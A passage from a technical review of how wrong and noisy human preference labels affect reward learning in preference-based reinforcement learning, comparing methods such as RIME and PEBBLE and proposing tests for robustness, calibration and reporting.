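The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 3 produces 5% errors, but the same task with rewards ten times as large would have a gap of 30 and practically no errors. Papers that use this teacher should therefore report the share of wrong labels as well as $\beta$.

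Wrong labels did much more damage than skipped or tied ones, which on Quadruped, a difficult walking task, even led to better policies than the oracle's labels. Cheng and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they trained PEBBLE with the same teachers. These are average returns over five runs:

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 |
| Tie-giving | 931 | 743 |
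| Skipping | 904 | 776 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 |
| Mistaken, 30% reversed | 431 | 125 |

A tie pulls the reward gap towards zero, which is nearly right for two similar clips, and a skip only withholds information, but a reversed label pushes the reward in the wrong direction. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that the stochastic teacher is unbiased but noisy on close pairs, while the mistaken teacher also gets easy pairs wrong, producing labels that no reward function can explain. The accuracy model with $q_k = 0.9$ can explain these labels. Softening every label from 1 to 0.95 is simpler, but it barely helped in B-Pref's test on Walker.

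Many later studies use these teachers, including Xue and colleagues' work with a simulated crowd and Kim and colleagues' tests with "good" and "bad" labels. Most robustness tests, including Cheng and colleagues' main one, use only the mistaken teacher. Cheng and colleagues say that the difference between B-Pref's errors and those of real people needs more study.

### Why uniform flips are an easy test

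Flipping every label with the same probability weakens each preference but usually leaves the majority correct. If nine people label each pair and 20% of their answers are wrong at random, the majority is right on 98% of pairs. If the same number of errors all fall on one fifth of the pairs, because the gripper hides the object there and everyone misjudges it, the majority is right on only 80% of pairs.

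A reward model widens the difference between scattered errors and errors concentrated on similar clips. It pools labels on similar clips, so scattered errors largely cancel out, while concentrated errors reinforce one another. Scattered errors also fall on clear-cut pairs, where a filter can easily detect them.

### Errors that depend on the trajectories

Li and colleagues replaced the constant flip rate with a function of the two trajectories. They tested several versions:

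- Similarity errors occur on pairs that are close together, either in their raw states and actions or in a neural network's compressed description of them.
- Magnitude errors depend on how much the clips differ in one feature, such as the torque at the joints.
- Margin errors occur on the pairs for which the reward model currently predicts the smallest gap.
- Hybrid errors combine the margin with similarity or magnitude.
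- Adversarial errors fall where the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer, so that RIME's filter is likely to accept them.

Anyone reproducing the magnitude errors should check the published formula, because it contradicts the paper's assumption that the order of the clips doesn't matter. When the torques differ by 1, the formula gives a flip rate of about two thirds if the first clip has the higher torque and about one third if the second does.

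The tests covered three locomotion tasks and three arm tasks, with 10% to 40% wrong labels and five runs per setting. These are RIME's returns at 30%:

| Task | Uniform | Magnitude | Margin | Similarity and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 625 | 498 | 369 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 440 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 216 | 195 | 156 |
| Button Press | 2782 | 3477 | 865 | 1124 |
| Hammer | 2391 | 1477 | 860 | 821 |
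| Sweep Into | 1718 | 3897 | 1618 | 385 |

Margin errors and the hybrid seriously reduced performance on most tasks. At a 40% error rate on Cheetah, RIME earned 309 with uniform errors and almost nothing with the hybrid. The filter's formula may explain this. When the model gives both answers a 50% chance, a correct label and a wrong one both score 0.69, so the filter cannot separate them. Magnitude errors were easier to handle than uniform ones on half the tasks, perhaps because they all fall in one recognisable region.

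Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. SURF uses the reward model to label extra pairs, and it often did worst, perhaps because the model is then trained on its own mistakes. On Cheetah with 30% margin errors, RIME scored 182, well below PEBBLE's 322 and RUNE's 413.

The evidence against RIME is weaker on other tasks. Across all types and rates of error, it failed to come first among the four methods in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But if all four were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the Cheetah result counts against RIME. On Button Press, RIME beat PEBBLE in 19 of the 20 settings where both were tested.

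An experiment with a vision-language model as the teacher shows that the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much wrong labels harm learning. A small Qwen 2.5 model mislabelled 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task, mostly pairs of similar images. The agent still learned, with a return of −201, whereas flipping labels uniformly at random at the same rate led to a return of −2237.

When Li and colleagues knew where errors were likely, they could train on only the least suspect pairs, and this consistently beat RIME on Walker with similarity errors. A real project would first have to find out where its labellers make errors.

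### A test plan from clean labels to a real robot

Each test below compares the full method with a control. The control has the same network, base algorithm, labels and random seeds, but uses a uniform prior or treats all labellers as equally reliable.

1. Clean labels. The two versions should score about the same. If the full method is already far ahead, something other than its handling of conflict is helping. Offline tests also need a run with a wrong reward. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many standard data sets, policies do well even when the reward is zero everywhere or has its sign reversed. Such data sets can't show that a better reward model improves the policy.
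2. Uniform flips, from 10% to 40%. The full method should lose less than the control. If it falls from 90 to 80 while the control falls from 88 to 60, its lead grows from 2 points to 20, so 18 points are due to its handling of errors. Its estimate of labeller accuracy should also follow the true flip rate.
3. Errors tied to trajectory features, at the same overall rates. The full method should be less confident about the affected pairs, and its lead should come mainly from them. The experimenter should choose those pairs in advance. If margin errors follow each method's own reward model, as in Li and colleagues' tests, the two versions train on different labels.
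4. Mixed labellers. With careful, careless, guessing and reversing labellers, the estimated reliabilities should match the true ones, and the lead should disappear when someone shuffles the labeller codes.
5. A reversed majority. Without outside information, the method should fail, because it needs more reliable labellers than reversers. If it succeeds anyway, something else is supplying the answer. A few check questions should then repair it. Suppose the prior makes each labeller nine times as likely to be reliable as reversed. With three reversers and one reliable labeller, the prior favours the flipped reward by 81 to 1. If the correct reward gives each of three obvious answers a 95% chance and the flipped one gives it 5%, those answers turn the odds into about 85 to 1 for the correct reward.
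6. Groups with different aims. More labels should narrow the uncertainty about what each group wants but leave the measured disagreement between the groups unchanged. If the method trains a policy per group, each group should prefer its own policy to the control's.
7. Real people. Nobody knows the true reward here, so people who didn't label the training data should compare the final policies without knowing which is which. The full method should win these comparisons and also predict held-out labels better than the control.
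8. A real robot. Both policies should face the same starting positions in random order. The full method should have fewer bad failures, and the movements it marked as uncertain should go wrong more often than the rest. Twenty trials each are rarely enough. If one policy succeeds 16 times and the other 12, the 20-point difference has a standard error of 14 points.

The early tests are cheap because a program supplies the labels, so a team can drop a weak method before paying people to label. If the method leaves out labeller codes or group membership, the fourth and sixth tests can only show how much damage that omission does.

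### Checking the uncertainty itself

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For preference labels, we should compare the model's predictions with the share of people who chose each clip. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparing them with the majority's choice is misleading when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer $A$ on every pair. A model that predicts 60% is exactly right, but measured against the majority it looks underconfident, and a model that predicts 99% looks nearly perfect.

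Suppose a project holds out 100 pairs, has ten people label each one, and groups the pairs by the predicted share for the clip that the model favours:

| Predicted share | Pairs | Observed share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 54% | 1 point |
| 75% | 30 | 66% | 9 points |
| 95% | 30 | 80% | 15 points |

The average difference, weighted by the number of pairs, is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 15 = 7.6$ points. The model is overconfident, especially on pairs where it predicts a strong preference. Halving every reward gap changes the predictions to 52%, 63% and 81% and cuts the average difference to about 1.8 points. The correction should be checked on a second set of held-out pairs. Halving the gaps doesn't change the order of the rewards, so a policy that only maximises average reward would behave as before.

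This check covers the predicted shares but not the width of a Beta posterior, which needs repeated labels on individual pairs. If the posterior for a pair is $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ with mean $m$, the number of people who choose $A$ among $n$ new labellers should have variance

$$n\,m(1-m)\,\frac{a+b+n}{a+b+1}.$$

$\mathrm{Beta}(4,1)$ and $\mathrm{Beta}(40,10)$ both predict an average of eight votes out of ten, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.4. If the counts for pairs with a $\mathrm{Beta}(4,1)$ posterior typically differ from eight by 3, the posterior is too narrow. A prior that counts the same votes twice could cause this.

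Replacing the learned prior with a uniform one tests whether the learned prior helps the policy. This change doubled UA-PbRL's violations on Risky Ant. But a learned prior is often stronger as well as better informed, and either difference could affect the result. If its two parameters add up to 20 on average, the comparison should also include $\mathrm{Beta}(10,10)$ for every trajectory, which matches that average strength. Another useful control is to shuffle the learned priors among the trajectories, so that they keep their strength but no longer match the trajectories they were learned for.

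Another test is to shuffle the labeller codes across the answers, keeping the number of answers per code and the kinds of clip each code covers. If three labellers are right 90% of the time and one is right 10% of the time, shuffling should bring all four estimates close to 70%. If the policy performs just as well afterwards, the method isn't gaining anything from knowing who answered.

Refitting only the reward model and comparing predictions on held-out labels takes less compute. If the codes carried no information, the real ones would have a one in 20 chance of predicting better than all of 19 shuffled versions. With human labellers, this test also shows whether they differ enough for their codes to be useful.

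### What to report

Average task success can hide rare accidents, so reports should also give the average over the worst tenth of episodes. With 100 episodes, that average covers only ten, so a few unlucky trials can change it a lot.

Agreement needs to be reported separately for each group. If 90% of a six-person group and 10% of a four-person group would choose a policy, it has 58% support overall. A policy that 58% of each group would choose has the same overall support, but the first policy leaves the smaller group much worse off.

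The number of labels should include repeats, check questions and labels used to tune settings. Cheng and colleagues gave all methods more labels at higher error rates, which makes errors look less harmful. RIME's return on Walker fell from 909 at 10% errors to 741 at 30%, but it was trained on twice as many labels at 30%. With 500 labels at both error rates, it fell to 493.

Results should also be reported with the number of random seeds and a confidence interval. B-Pref divides each return by the return from training on the true reward, then reports the average of the middle half of ten runs with a 95% confidence interval. This average is stable, but it can leave out two runs that collapsed completely. These failures matter in a test of robustness, so the individual runs should be available too.

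### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

A score of 80 with 30% wrong labels means little unless the reader knows how the test was set up. The errors may be uniform or concentrated on similar clips. One method may have twice as many labels as another, which matters because doubling the labels raised RIME's success on Button Press from 39% to 80% at the same error rate. The base algorithms also differ. TREND starts from demonstrations, RIME builds on online training with PEBBLE, and Rajaram and colleagues use fixed recordings. The units vary too, since Cheng and colleagues report success rates on the arm tasks and Li and colleagues report returns.

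Scores can disagree even when the set-ups are nearly the same. Both teams trained RIME and PEBBLE on Walker with 1,000 labels, 30% of them flipped at random:

| Study | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 741 | 431 |
| Li and colleagues | 363 | 535 |

RIME leads by 310 points in one study and trails by 172 in the other. Li and colleagues say they followed RIME's set-up, and the cause of the reversal is unclear. Comparing RIME's score from the first study with PEBBLE's from the second would give a third result.

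To compare methods fairly, researchers need to run them all in the same code, on the same labels and seeds, and put the same effort into tuning each one. This depends on researchers publishing their code. Li and colleagues left TREND out of their tests because they could not find a public version of it.
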